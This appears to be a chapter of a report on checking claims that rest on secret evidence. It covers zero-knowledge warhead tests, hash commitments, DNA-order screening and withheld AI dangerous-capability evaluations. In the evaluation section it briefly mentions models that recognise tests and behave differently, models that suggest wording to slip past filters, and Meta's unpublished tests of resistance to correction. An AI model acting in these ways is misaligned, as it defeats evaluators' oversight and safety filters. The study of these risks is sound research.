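Readers who can see only the public version of a report have to take the rest on trust. In an attestation, a trusted party states that it has checked the withheld evidence and says what it concluded. The nuclear committee made one when it wrote that classified evidence supported its earlier conclusions, and such statements now appear in reports on AI systems too.

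The value of an attestation depends on how often the body that makes it would say the same thing if it were false. The Academies' committee recommended this kind of reasoning for warnings in general, with an allowance for both false alarms and missed signals. Let *p* be the reader's initial belief that a danger is serious. Let *a* be the chance that the body says "serious" when it is, and *b* the chance that it says so when it isn't. After hearing "serious", the reader should believe it with probability

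pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If *p* is 20 per cent, *a* is 80 per cent and *b* is 30 per cent, the reader's belief rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24), or 40 per cent. The danger is still more likely than not to be minor. If a second, independent body with the same record agrees, belief rises to 64 per cent.

| What the reader hears, starting from a belief of 20% | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| One body says "serious" | 40% |
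| One body says "not serious" | 7% |
| Two independent bodies say "serious" | 64% |
| Two bodies say "serious", with an even chance that the second just repeats the first | 48% |
| A body that raises false alarms 60% of the time says "serious" | 25% |

A second opinion adds much less evidence if both bodies attended the same briefing. An agency's attestation is also weaker evidence if the agency wants a bigger budget to deal with the danger, because it then has a reason to raise the alarm whether or not the secret evidence supports it. The nuclear committee's statement is weaker for a similar reason, since the committee was checking its own earlier work.

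Nobody knows *a* and *b* precisely for a real body. A panel can learn something about *a* and *b* from old attestations if the evidence behind those attestations has since become public. It should also ask exactly what the body checked. The experts who reviewed France's fallout doses in 2009 assumed that the official data were correct, so their approval was not evidence that the data were correct.

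### Who could clear an international panel

Each government decides who can read its secrets, and it normally clears its own citizens. An international organisation cannot grant that clearance. NATO members accept one another's clearances for the alliance's secrets, but a UN panel would include scientists from rival states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would also make it harder to show weapon designs to panel members from countries without nuclear weapons. If each government cleared only its own citizens, most authors would have to sign conclusions they could not check.

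Two international inspectorates handle confidential information from governments that distrust each other. One, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard inspection agreement, it may pass a state's information only to its governing board and to staff who need it for their work. It may publish summaries only if the board decides to and the states concerned agree. A state can insist that inspectors study especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises, so that no copy leaves the country. States may also reject individual inspectors.

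The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sorts information into three levels of sensitivity and gives staff access on a need-to-know basis. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A special commission hears disputes over breaches, and the director-general can waive the immunity of a staff member who commits a serious breach.

These rules have not prevented every leak. Internal documents leaked in 2019 questioned the OPCW's findings on a suspected chlorine attack in the Syrian town of Douma. An inquiry concluded that two former inspectors had broken confidentiality. The OPCW stood by its findings, but critics used the documents to argue that it had suppressed dissent. A panel that met in secret would face the same accusation whenever a member disagreed. It could reduce this risk by letting members publish dissents with any secret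 details removed.

The IAEA also gives member states a confidential account of its inspections each year and publishes a short statement of its conclusions. Until 1991 it reported no diversion of nuclear material in Iraq, while Iraq was running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA's conclusions covered the material that Iraq had declared, and much of the programme was elsewhere. Readers who took the conclusions as a judgment of Iraq's intentions were misled.

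A risk panel could copy the inspectorates' secrecy agreements and reading rooms, but it would lack the inspectors' legal position. States give inspectors information because a treaty they have joined requires it. No treaty requires a nuclear-armed state to explain its targets or alert procedures to a group of scientists. The inspectorates also promise to keep most of what they learn confidential, whereas a panel exists to inform the public.

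A more realistic plan would leave the clearances with the governments. The panel could put the same written questions to cleared scientists in several countries and publish every answer, along with what each group had read and what it had asked for but not received. Each government would still choose which files its scientists read, and some would choose scientists to suit themselves. But American and Russian scientists would be unlikely to have read the same files, so if they agreed that a danger was serious, their answers would come closer to the 64 per cent in the table than to the 48 per cent.

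## Checking a claim without seeing the secret behind it

When cleared scientists describe secret files, readers have to take their word for what the files contain. Other methods let an outsider test a few narrow claims without seeing the evidence. Some use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

| Method | What stays hidden | What an outsider learns |
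|---|---|---|
| Information barrier | Radiation measurements of a warhead | Whether the warhead passes an agreed test |
| Zero-knowledge warhead test | The same measurements, which nobody records | Whether the warhead matches a reference warhead |
| Hidden-list screening | A list of dangerous DNA sequences, and a customer's order | Whether the order matches anything on the list |
| Hash commitment | A document | Whether a document published later is the same one |
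| Zero-knowledge proof of a calculation | A design or a set of data | Whether it passes a published check |

### Information barriers

Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed weapons, and inspectors can check those limits by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage would be harder to check, because a state could hand over dummies for dismantling and keep the real ones. Radiation measurements would expose a dummy, but they would also reveal the design of a real warhead.

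An information barrier is a device that takes the measurements, analyses them internally and shows the inspector only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes two kinds of test for such a device. An attribute test checks a few agreed properties. The one that the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on from 1996 to 2002 confirmed only that an item contained at least a minimum amount of plutonium with a suitable mix of isotopes. A state that knows the thresholds can cheat, because if the minimum were 2 kilograms, for example, it could remove plutonium from a warhead that contained more until 2 kilograms were left. A template test is harder to fool because it compares the item's whole pattern of radiation with that of a warhead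 already accepted as genuine.

With either test, both sides have to trust the device. The state that owns the warheads must be sure the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure the green light is accurate. The device usually stays with the owner between inspections, so the owner has time to tamper with it. According to Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, an inspector could extract secret data, and an owner could make harmless objects register as warheads. The inspector cannot simply take the device apart afterwards, because it has handled classified measurements.

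### A warhead test that never records the secret

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* a template test that needs no barrier because it never records anything secret. In *Physics World*'s explanation, Alice has two cups of *N* marbles each and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without revealing *N*. She puts 100 − *N* marbles into each of two buckets beforehand. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If both hold 100, he has evidence that the cups were equal, but the count doesn't reveal *N* because he could have predicted 100 himself.

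In the warhead test, the owner fires neutrons at the warhead, and detectors behind it count those that get through. Dense parts stop more of them, so together the counts form an image of the inside. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. It has no electronics to tamper with. Before the inspection, the owner secretly preloads each detector with bubbles. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, give the rule:

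preload + expected count = agreed total

Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 bubbles, the number a detector would record with nothing in the way. Behind a thin part of the warhead, 3,000 neutrons would register, so the owner preloads 2,000 bubbles. Behind a dense part, only 1,200 would register, so the owner preloads 3,800. Both detectors end at 5,000, and the inspector cannot tell which was behind the dense part.

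The owner could try to pass off a fake by preparing a different preload for it. Suppose the real warhead lets 3,000 neutrons through and the fake lets 3,600 through. The owner preloads one detector with 2,000 bubbles for the real warhead and another with 1,400 for the fake. The inspector then chooses at random which detector to use on which item.

| Inspector's choice | Real warhead | Fake |
|---|---|---|
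| The pairing the owner wanted | 3,000 + 2,000 = 5,000 | 3,600 + 1,400 = 5,000 |
| The other pairing | 3,000 + 1,400 = 4,400 | 3,600 + 2,000 = 5,600 |

An owner who cheats escapes detection half the time in one round, but only one time in 32 over five rounds. Cheating also puts the owner's secrets at risk, because the inspector can see from totals of 4,400 and 5,600 how the two items differ.

Random variation could reveal the secret too. Counts of this kind have a standard deviation equal to the square root of their average. If the owner preloaded exactly 2,000 and 3,800 bubbles, only the neutrons passing through the warhead would vary. The first total would have a standard deviation of about 55 and the second about 35, so an inspector who saw enough repeated measurements could work out the hidden counts. The owner therefore has to let the preloads vary randomly as well, which gives every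 total the same standard deviation of about 71.

The designers simulated the test on a 19-centimetre ball of plastic, graphite and metal rings, a type of object that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging equipment. In the 2013 simulation, they replaced the ball's tungsten with lead and set the test to wrongly reject 5 per cent of genuine items. With 60 to 65 detectors, it accepted fewer than 1 per cent of the altered ones. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a set of slides by Glaser and Goldston (2015), shows a harder case from the *Nature* paper, in which 543 grams of tungsten, or 7 per cent of the total, was missing.

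### The experiment and the missing reference warhead

Sébastien Philippe, who later recalculated the French fallout doses, led the first physical trial, reported in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016). His team arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium to stand in for a warhead and placed seven preloaded detectors behind them. They tested one arrangement identical to the reference and four altered ones. The totals for the identical arrangement varied around the agreed number as chance would predict. The test clearly detected a mirror-image arrangement, an added steel cube and a missing one.

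The fourth alteration, an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to detect. A genuine item would give a result at least as unusual 1.3 per cent of the time, so inspectors would have caught the swap with a rejection limit of 5 per cent but missed it with a limit of 1 per cent. The two sides have to agree on the limit beforehand, and a higher limit catches more fakes but also rejects more genuine warheads.

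Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds for a larger inspection. Suppose an owner presents one genuine reference and *n* − 1 identical fakes, with a matching preload for each. All the pairings are right only if the genuine preload ends up on the reference, which happens once in *n* times. If a wrong pairing still passes with probability β, the owner escapes with a probability of at most

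1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten items and a β of 0.1, this is 19 per cent for one round and less than 1 per cent for three rounds. The experiment used only one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it demonstrated the principle but not a working inspection system.

Reviewers at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers American nuclear weapons, found a more basic gap. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues pointed out that the test shows only that the items match one another, so they could all be identical empty containers. The inspector therefore needs at least one warhead known to be real, and someone must guard it between inspections. Glaser and colleagues suggest choosing it at random from weapons deployed on missiles, because a state would be reckless to rely on dummies there. This is sensible, but the test then depends on a judgement about how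 states behave, which the inspector cannot confirm by measuring neutrons.

An honest mistake could also leak secrets. If the warhead is slightly out of line with the detectors, its edges show up in the totals, and if the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector sees the whole preload. Glaser and Goldston proposed that someone photograph the detectors without developing the film. The owner could then check the detectors privately for leaks before handing them over, and the inspector could later develop the film to make sure the owner had not changed them.

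For an international panel, the most important objection from Marleau and colleagues is that a zero-knowledge proof of this kind may not convince people who weren't present. The inspector can trust the result because the inspector made the random choices, but anyone else has to consider whether the owner and inspector staged it together. Scientists on a panel would still depend on the inspectors' word, though they could reduce the risk of collusion by asking that rival states send inspectors.

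*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment with another design, which hides an object behind an "encrypting filter" so that inspectors can learn only the combined contents of object and filter. According to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, nobody has fully worked out an optimal procedure despite decades of research. Even a perfect procedure would check only the warheads a state declared, so it could confirm that 100 declared warheads were real but not that the state owned only 100.

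### Screening DNA orders against a hidden list

DNA synthesis companies check orders against lists of sequences from dangerous germs and toxins. Any company that holds a full list could leak it. An order may also reveal what drug a customer is developing. SecureDNA, a free system run by a foundation of the same name, checks orders without showing the list to the companies or the orders to the people who keep the list.

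*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) identifies the underlying tool as an oblivious pseudorandom function, a way to scramble data with someone else's secret key without showing them the data. A common version works as follows:

1. The company's software divides the order into short pieces and turns each piece into a number *x*.
2. It picks a random number *r*, raises *x* to that power and sends out only the result, xʳ.
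3. Several servers, each holding part of a secret key *k*, together raise this to the power *k* and return xʳᵏ.
4. The software removes *r*, which leaves xᵏ.
5. The database holds every dangerous piece *h* in the same scrambled form, hᵏ. If xᵏ equals one of these, the order contains a listed piece.

The calculation uses arithmetic in which raising a number to a power is easy but working backwards is impractical. This keeps *x* hidden from the servers and the list hidden from the company. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), even a Raspberry Pi, a small, very cheap computer, can screen more than 100 DNA letters a second. A laboratory with a good reason to order a listed sequence can present an electronic exemption approved by its local biosafety authority.

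The system cannot keep the list completely secret, because a customer whose order matches learns that the sequence is on it. Someone could send many sequences to learn what the list contains, so SecureDNA looks for suspicious patterns of matches. The 2025 analysis also found weaknesses in how the parts of the system identify one another. It concluded that if the standard encryption of the internet connection failed, the system would still keep orders secret but would meet none of its other security goals. Outside analysts could find these weaknesses despite the secrecy of the list because the software is open.

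Even a correct comparison can miss hazards that the list doesn't cover. *CRC-Screen* (2026) describes how screening by resemblance can miss a protein redesigned by AI, which may keep its function while no longer looking enough like the original to trigger a match. Keeping the list secret also makes omissions harder to notice, because outside biologists cannot read it and object.

They could still estimate its coverage. Suppose a second group of trusted experts independently collects and submits 200 dangerous sequences, and the system recognises 180. The list then probably covers about 90 per cent of such sequences, and the group can publish that figure without naming any of them. The true coverage may well be lower, because both groups have read the same literature and are likely to have missed the same sequences.

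### Sealing a document with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or find a different file that produces it. Publishing the hash of a secret document therefore commits the publisher to that exact document. When the document is released, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that nobody has changed it. The undeveloped film in the warhead test would serve the same purpose.

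The AI company Anthropic began using hashes this way in April 2026, after its language model Claude Mythos Preview found large numbers of flaws in widely used software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) could not describe most of the flaws because more than 99 per cent were still unrepaired. They published hashes of some reports and promised to reveal each one within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw.

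Anthropic has since turned this into a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. By then, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had repaired 629 of them (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic publishes each finding once the period for private repair ends. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check the finding against the earlier hash.

A hash shows very little until someone opens the document. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". Six outside security firms provide better evidence. They reviewed 6,376 findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models and confirmed 94 per cent as real, but readers have to trust the firms. The ledger also did not prevent miscounting. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many of the flaws it had reported were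 duplicates of one another.

The "date committed" in Anthropic's ledger can also mislead. Anthropic takes it from its own records and says the date can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the hash. To prove that a document existed on a certain day, an outsider needs a copy of the hash that someone outside Anthropic had saved by then.

Another weakness is that people can choose which commitments to open. Someone who seals a separate prediction for each of the 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses can later open only the correct one and appear to have foreseen the result. A register that permanently lists every commitment solves this by letting readers see how many each person never opened. Anthropic does not delete hashes, but if it withdraws a finding before publication, the public sees only the hash, the date and a note that the finding was withdrawn.

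A government could commit to its nuclear warhead total by publishing a hash of the number now and revealing the number in 20 years, when historians could be sure that nobody had altered it in the meantime. It would have to add a long random string to the number before hashing it, because otherwise anybody could hash every number from 0 to 10,000 and see which matched.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) adds zero-knowledge proofs to commitments, so that states could show they were keeping to a treaty limit without revealing sensitive details of their forces. The paper presents a prototype and a simulation of its use. As with the neutron test, if a state left a warhead out of its records, its proof would still be valid but would cover an incomplete list.

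### A proof about a secret quantum circuit

In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof to warn people about an attack without explaining how to carry it out. Cryptocurrencies and many other systems rely on elliptic curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, announced that the attack might need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and only a few minutes. Earlier estimates of the number of qubits were about 20 times higher. Google withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations the computer would perform.

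Google published a program that tests a circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counts the resources it uses. It ran the program on its secret circuits and released a mathematical proof that they had passed. A circuit that gave wrong answers for one input in a thousand would have a 0.999⁹⁰²⁴ chance of passing every test, or about 1 in 8,000. A circuit that failed on one input in 100,000 would usually pass, but such rare failures would hardly hinder an attack.

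Within weeks, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that errors in the checking program let a specially prepared file hide the resources it used. The forged proof passed Google's verification while claiming fewer qubits than either of Google's circuits and none of the most resource-intensive operations. The file actually used almost six million of those operations, and the forgers could have claimed a more believable number than zero. The program has since been repaired, and Google's scientific claims still stand.

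Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs "redistribute trust" from scientific experts to programmers and cryptographers. This can be an improvement because thousands of programmers may inspect a published program, while only a handful of people may see a secret circuit. The company found the errors only because Google had released its program with good documentation.

The proof also covered only one step, which the attack repeats many times. The headline estimate of 500,000 qubits and a few minutes rests on further assumptions about future hardware, which physicists have to judge in the usual way. Rivals could learn from the announcement itself that an attack needing far fewer resources was possible, and no proof can remove that idea hazard. Trail of Bits used the published figures and earlier papers to work out one obstacle that Google's designers had probably overcome.

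### Open methods with secret data

A government could use the same technique for a risk assessment by publishing its program, keeping the data secret and proving that the program produced the stated result. If this had been done for the American bioterrorism assessment of 2006, outsiders reading the program might have found its mistake about repeated attacks sooner. The proof itself would not have exposed the mistake, because the program did produce the wrong figures. Officials would also have to remove the names of germs and methods from the program, or it would become the ranked list of routes they wanted to hide.

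The secret data would still depend on judgement. If an analyst enters a 1 per cent yearly chance of attack, a proof can show that the analyst used that figure throughout, but not that 1 per cent is a reasonable estimate. The French fallout calculations could have passed such a check, because a proof would have confirmed the arithmetic even though a fallout measurement used in it was too low.

Commitments have a more practical use when a panel puts the same questions to cleared scientists in several countries. If the American group answers first, the Russian group can copy the answer or contradict it for political reasons. The panel could ask every group to add a random string to its answer, publish a hash of the result, and reveal the answer only after all the hashes are in. No group could then adjust its answer after seeing the others', though groups could still collude beforehand.

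## What is withheld about dangerous AI capabilities, and why

AI developers hold unclassified evidence that outsiders cannot see. Before releasing a powerful model, the larger companies run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether it can do or assist something that could cause severe harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that developers publish the results of biological and chemical tests in varying detail and sometimes withhold them entirely. A cryptographic proof could verify a model's score on a secret test, but not the quality of the test.

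### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation begins with a threat scenario, which describes who might misuse the model and what they would want from it. Testers then write questions or practical tasks that such a person would need help with. To try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation, they may reword their instructions, connect the model to other software or allow it several attempts. They then score the results, and the developer decides which safeguards to add, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

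| Part | What an attacker could learn | What a rival developer could learn | What a later model could do after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Which routes experts take seriously | Which risks to prepare for | Repeat the scenario to users |
| Questions and answers | Solutions to practical problems | How to train a model to pass | Score well from memory |
| Elicitation methods | How to get more help from the model | Ways to improve its own products | Recognise a test and behave differently |
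| Scores | Which model would help most | How its own model compares | Very little |
| Safeguards | Which requests get through | How to build similar filters | Suggest wording that avoids the filters |

Developers can publish the outline of a threat scenario with little risk. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a code-writing model, names two biological and chemical outcomes: people with low or moderate skill obtaining medium-impact weapons, and highly skilled people obtaining high-impact weapons. A scenario that named the weapon and the steps would be an attention hazard.

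Test questions need more protection. A question about a failed experiment does little harm alone, but with its answer it becomes practical advice. Questions also stop working as a test once they are published. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few of the novices given biology problems found questions from two public tests posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data on one of the tests early. A model trained on the questions may likewise answer from memory. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping evaluation materials secure so that developers cannot game them.

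OpenAI tested its GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, on unpublished experimental results, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Seven academics supplied 21 results, and the model had to predict whether each experiment would support a hypothesis, according to a company document quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). The test is small, and OpenAI will need new results once the academics publish these.

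Whether to withhold elicitation methods is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have reportedly built better software around some models and got better hacking performance from them than pre-release tests had measured. If a developer hides its methods, readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little effort in testing. Meta published its settings, including the instructions it gave each model and the maximum answer length. Most were the ones the models' makers recommended, so publishing them gave attackers nothing new.

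Test scores do not reveal methods, but an attacker can use them to compare models. On one virology test in Meta's report, a freely downloadable model scored 41 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for Meta's own model and 22 per cent for human experts. This ranking is slightly useful to an attacker choosing which model to download, but much more useful to a government that wants to know how far the technology has advanced. Meta could publish it without releasing the test questions.

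Safeguard scores also go out of date. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by the biosecurity research group SecureBio, describes sending 542 biology requests to many companies' models at regular intervals. The requests range from harmless ones to the few topics on which SecureBio thinks models should refuse everyone. Between early October and early November 2026, most models' results barely changed, but the share of benign requests that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent, an increase that would not appear in a report published at the model's launch.

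### Security, business and reputation

Some of this secrecy protects developers' commercial interests rather than the public. Developers have a security reason to withhold an answer key or a list of requests that get past a filter, because either would help an attacker. Elicitation methods can also be trade secrets, because a technique that gets a model's best work in biology may also improve its work for paying customers. Song and colleagues want secure facilities for outside auditors, partly to protect developers' intellectual property and partly to prevent theft of the models. Preventing theft serves both business and security interests, since a thief could run a stolen model without its filters.

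Developers may also withhold results that would embarrass them or that they don't trust. Meta tested whether its coding model resisted correction or sought power. It reported that the results raised no concerns, but left them out because it thought the research was too immature to interpret. The results would not help an attacker, so only the scientific reason could justify withholding them. Readers can consider that reason because Meta gave it, but when a company cites only "sensitivity", they cannot tell which interest it is protecting.

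### Why researchers cannot simply test the real thing

The most direct test of biological risk would be to give people an AI model and see whether they could make a weapon with it. Bengio and colleagues list several obstacles to research of this kind:

- A study of AI assistance with weapons, or its publication, might inadvertently break national security laws, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention.
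- The results might themselves be an information hazard.
- Governments classify much of the relevant data, especially on how states use AI.

The legal risk is greatest for studies of uplift, which measure how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it, because these studies have to let people attempt the task. A carefully designed study might well count as protective work under the Biological Weapons Convention, but the convention has no inspectorate to confirm this beforehand. Tests of whether a model can design nuclear weapons face a further difficulty. American law treats such designs as "born classified", meaning classified from the moment they are created, so a company whose model produced a workable design might find that it had classified information on its own computers.

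Classification leaves a different gap, in the evidence about skilled users. Researchers can measure how much a model helps a student with no experience, but an intelligence service may be the only body that knows whether a state's weapons scientists are using one. Bengio and colleagues say experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps people who already have the skills or enables people who don't. If it mainly helps skilled people, the classified evidence matters more than any study of students.

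Developers have mostly responded to this uncertainty with precautions. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released models with extra safeguards against biological or chemical misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence" that its models had reached the threshold, and Anthropic said it could not rule out that its own had.

### How well harmless tasks stand in for harmful ones

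Researchers usually avoid the legal and safety problems by using a proxy task, a harmless task that needs similar skills to a harmful one. They can replace the organism, the work or the setting. For one of its tests, Meta had experts choose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones and write detailed protocols for obtaining and growing them. The experts adapted these into 60 protocols for different conditions, then turned them into 400 multiple-choice questions. Meta keeps the questions private even though the organisms are low-risk, because a good proxy task requires much the same knowledge as the harmful one.

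A proxy task usually covers only some of the steps in an attack. Let *a* be a person's chance of completing the steps that the test covers and *b* the chance of completing the others. AI help then multiplies the chance of overall success by

(a₁ × b₁) / (a₀ × b₀)

where 1 means with AI and 0 means without. Suppose the test shows that AI doubles *a*. Overall success also doubles if AI makes no difference to the other steps. It quadruples if AI doubles *b* as well, and does not change at all if bad advice halves *b*. The test result is the same in all three cases.

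Written tests can greatly overstate what a novice could do in a laboratory. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were 4.2 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. A laboratory trial with models of the same generation found no such gain.

A computer test can also understate a model's ability. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. All three attempts in the laboratory succeeded, a better rate than in simulation. The researchers suspect that the model had not always checked its work in the simulator. In the laboratory experiment, they showed it each error message and let it correct the instructions before the robot started. An attacker would presumably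 do the same, so the simulation was the less realistic test here.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, and received instruction only in safety and the use of AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

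The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure liquids and genetic material, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. They had to work out the methods themselves and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without AI, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI tended to get further through each task even when they didn't finish it. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one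 about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. Its planners had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few participants finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the process from end to end.

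More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a skill that scientists traditionally pick up from a mentor, though many people had expected a lack of tacit knowledge to stop the novices. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial's low completion rate is some evidence against this, but it was partly due to another cause.

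*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that poor manual skill was the main problem. But many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a suitable method, so the success rate for the manual work could have been as high as 41 per cent. Choosing the pieces requires only sequence analysis, and the AI models often got it wrong.

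If the 31 people who used the wrong pieces or method had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate, about 13 more would have completed the task, roughly doubling the total. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

### What the trial says about current models

The participants used the best models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Most of those models are now about a year and a half old. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the trial. METR estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million and recommends running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker written tests.

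Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back in 2025, and that they handle badly worded questions much better. This removes one cause of failure but doesn't show how many novices would now finish, because the 2025 participants also struggled to produce the virus. Since the models have improved, the 2025 result is not a reliable upper limit for GPT-6.2 or its competitors.

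Trials of newer models can be too small to settle the matter. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices tried to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either the company's new Beam model or an existing one, Kimi K3. They did no laboratory work, and the results were not statistically significant. One person in the Kimi group earned about 85 per cent of that group's combined score, so the comparison could have depended on which group that person was assigned to. The trial also measured only what Beam would add when Kimi was already available, and could not show how much either model helped beyond what the internet already provides.

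Estimating risk from uplift takes another step. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently thought that laboratory skill was only one of the barriers to causing an outbreak.

Hong and colleagues also offer an example of how to publish sensitive research. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks and authorised publication. The board included representatives of two of the trial's funders, one of which, the Frontier Model Forum, represents AI companies. This is a potential conflict of interest, but the published design and figures let others criticise the result, as Rodriguez and colleagues did.

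### A filter for nuclear questions

Proxy tasks are less useful for nuclear weapons, because a company does not know which facts are secret and officials cannot tell it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories, instead spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment for dangerous nuclear knowledge. The two organisations then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. When they announced it in August 2025, Anthropic was already using it on some of Claude's traffic.

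They had to protect secrets on both sides. The NNSA could not share classified information, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. They worked around this in four steps:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate weapons work from questions about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic to see it.
2. Anthropic built the classifier from the list.
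3. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial test conversations, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled these conversations correctly, and Anthropic refined it.

In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful conversations, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all conversations correctly. An outsider can work out from these figures that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful, because the 5.2 per cent of harmful ones it missed made up 3.8 per cent of the total. If there were 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 per cent of harmless conversations would have a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of those 80.

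Even a low rate of false alarms matters when harmful conversations are rare. If 10 in every 100,000 nuclear conversations were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, it would catch nine or ten harmful conversations and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier had flagged some harmless discussions of events in the Middle East, and said that a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, had correctly cleared them. It also reported that the classifier had caught test prompts from staff who did not know it was running, but gave no error rates for real conversations.

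Outsiders also could not check whether the list of warning signs was complete, or whether the missed conversations were the most dangerous ones. The test could not reveal dangers the NNSA had overlooked, because both the list and the examples came from the NNSA. The announcement reported how well the filter worked on an artificial test, but did not say what the year of probing had found or how much help Claude could give a bomb-maker without the filter.

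### Whether secrecy lets developers distort the danger

Critics suspect developers of both exaggerating and understating the danger. A company that calls its model dangerous also advertises how capable it is, and may win rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. A company that wants to release a model quickly has an incentive to understate the danger. Outsiders have difficulty detecting either distortion if the evidence is private.

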